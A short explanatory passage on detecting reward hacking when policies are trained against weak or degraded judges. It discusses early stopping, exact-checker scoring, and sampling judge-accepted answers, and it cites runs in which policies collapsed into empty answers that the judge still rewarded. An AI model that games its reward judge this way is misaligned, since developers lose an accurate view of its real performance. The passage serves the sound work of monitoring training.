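Stopping early can produce a better model when the true reward rises and then falls, as it did for the medical policy trained with a weak rubric judge. If the true reward plateaus instead, going back to an earlier checkpoint saves computing time but doesn't produce a better model.

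The developer needs a score that doesn't depend on the judge to know when to stop training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter policy on deliberately degraded checkers and scores every rollout with an exact checker, so the gap between reward and truth can be measured at each step. Where checking every rollout exactly is impractical, the developer can mark a sample, but when success is rare, a small random sample contains too few successes to reveal a decline. If the true success rate is 1%, for example, a sample of 200 answers contains about two successes.

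Checking only the answers that the judge accepted is more informative. If the share of these that are correct fell from 90% at one checkpoint to 60% at a later one, the number correct in a sample of 50 would fall from about 45 to about 30. These checks have to be frequent, because in *AdvJudge-Zero* the policies that collapsed had mostly settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. Answer length is easy to track between checks, and tracking it would have revealed the failure in Zhao and colleagues' run.
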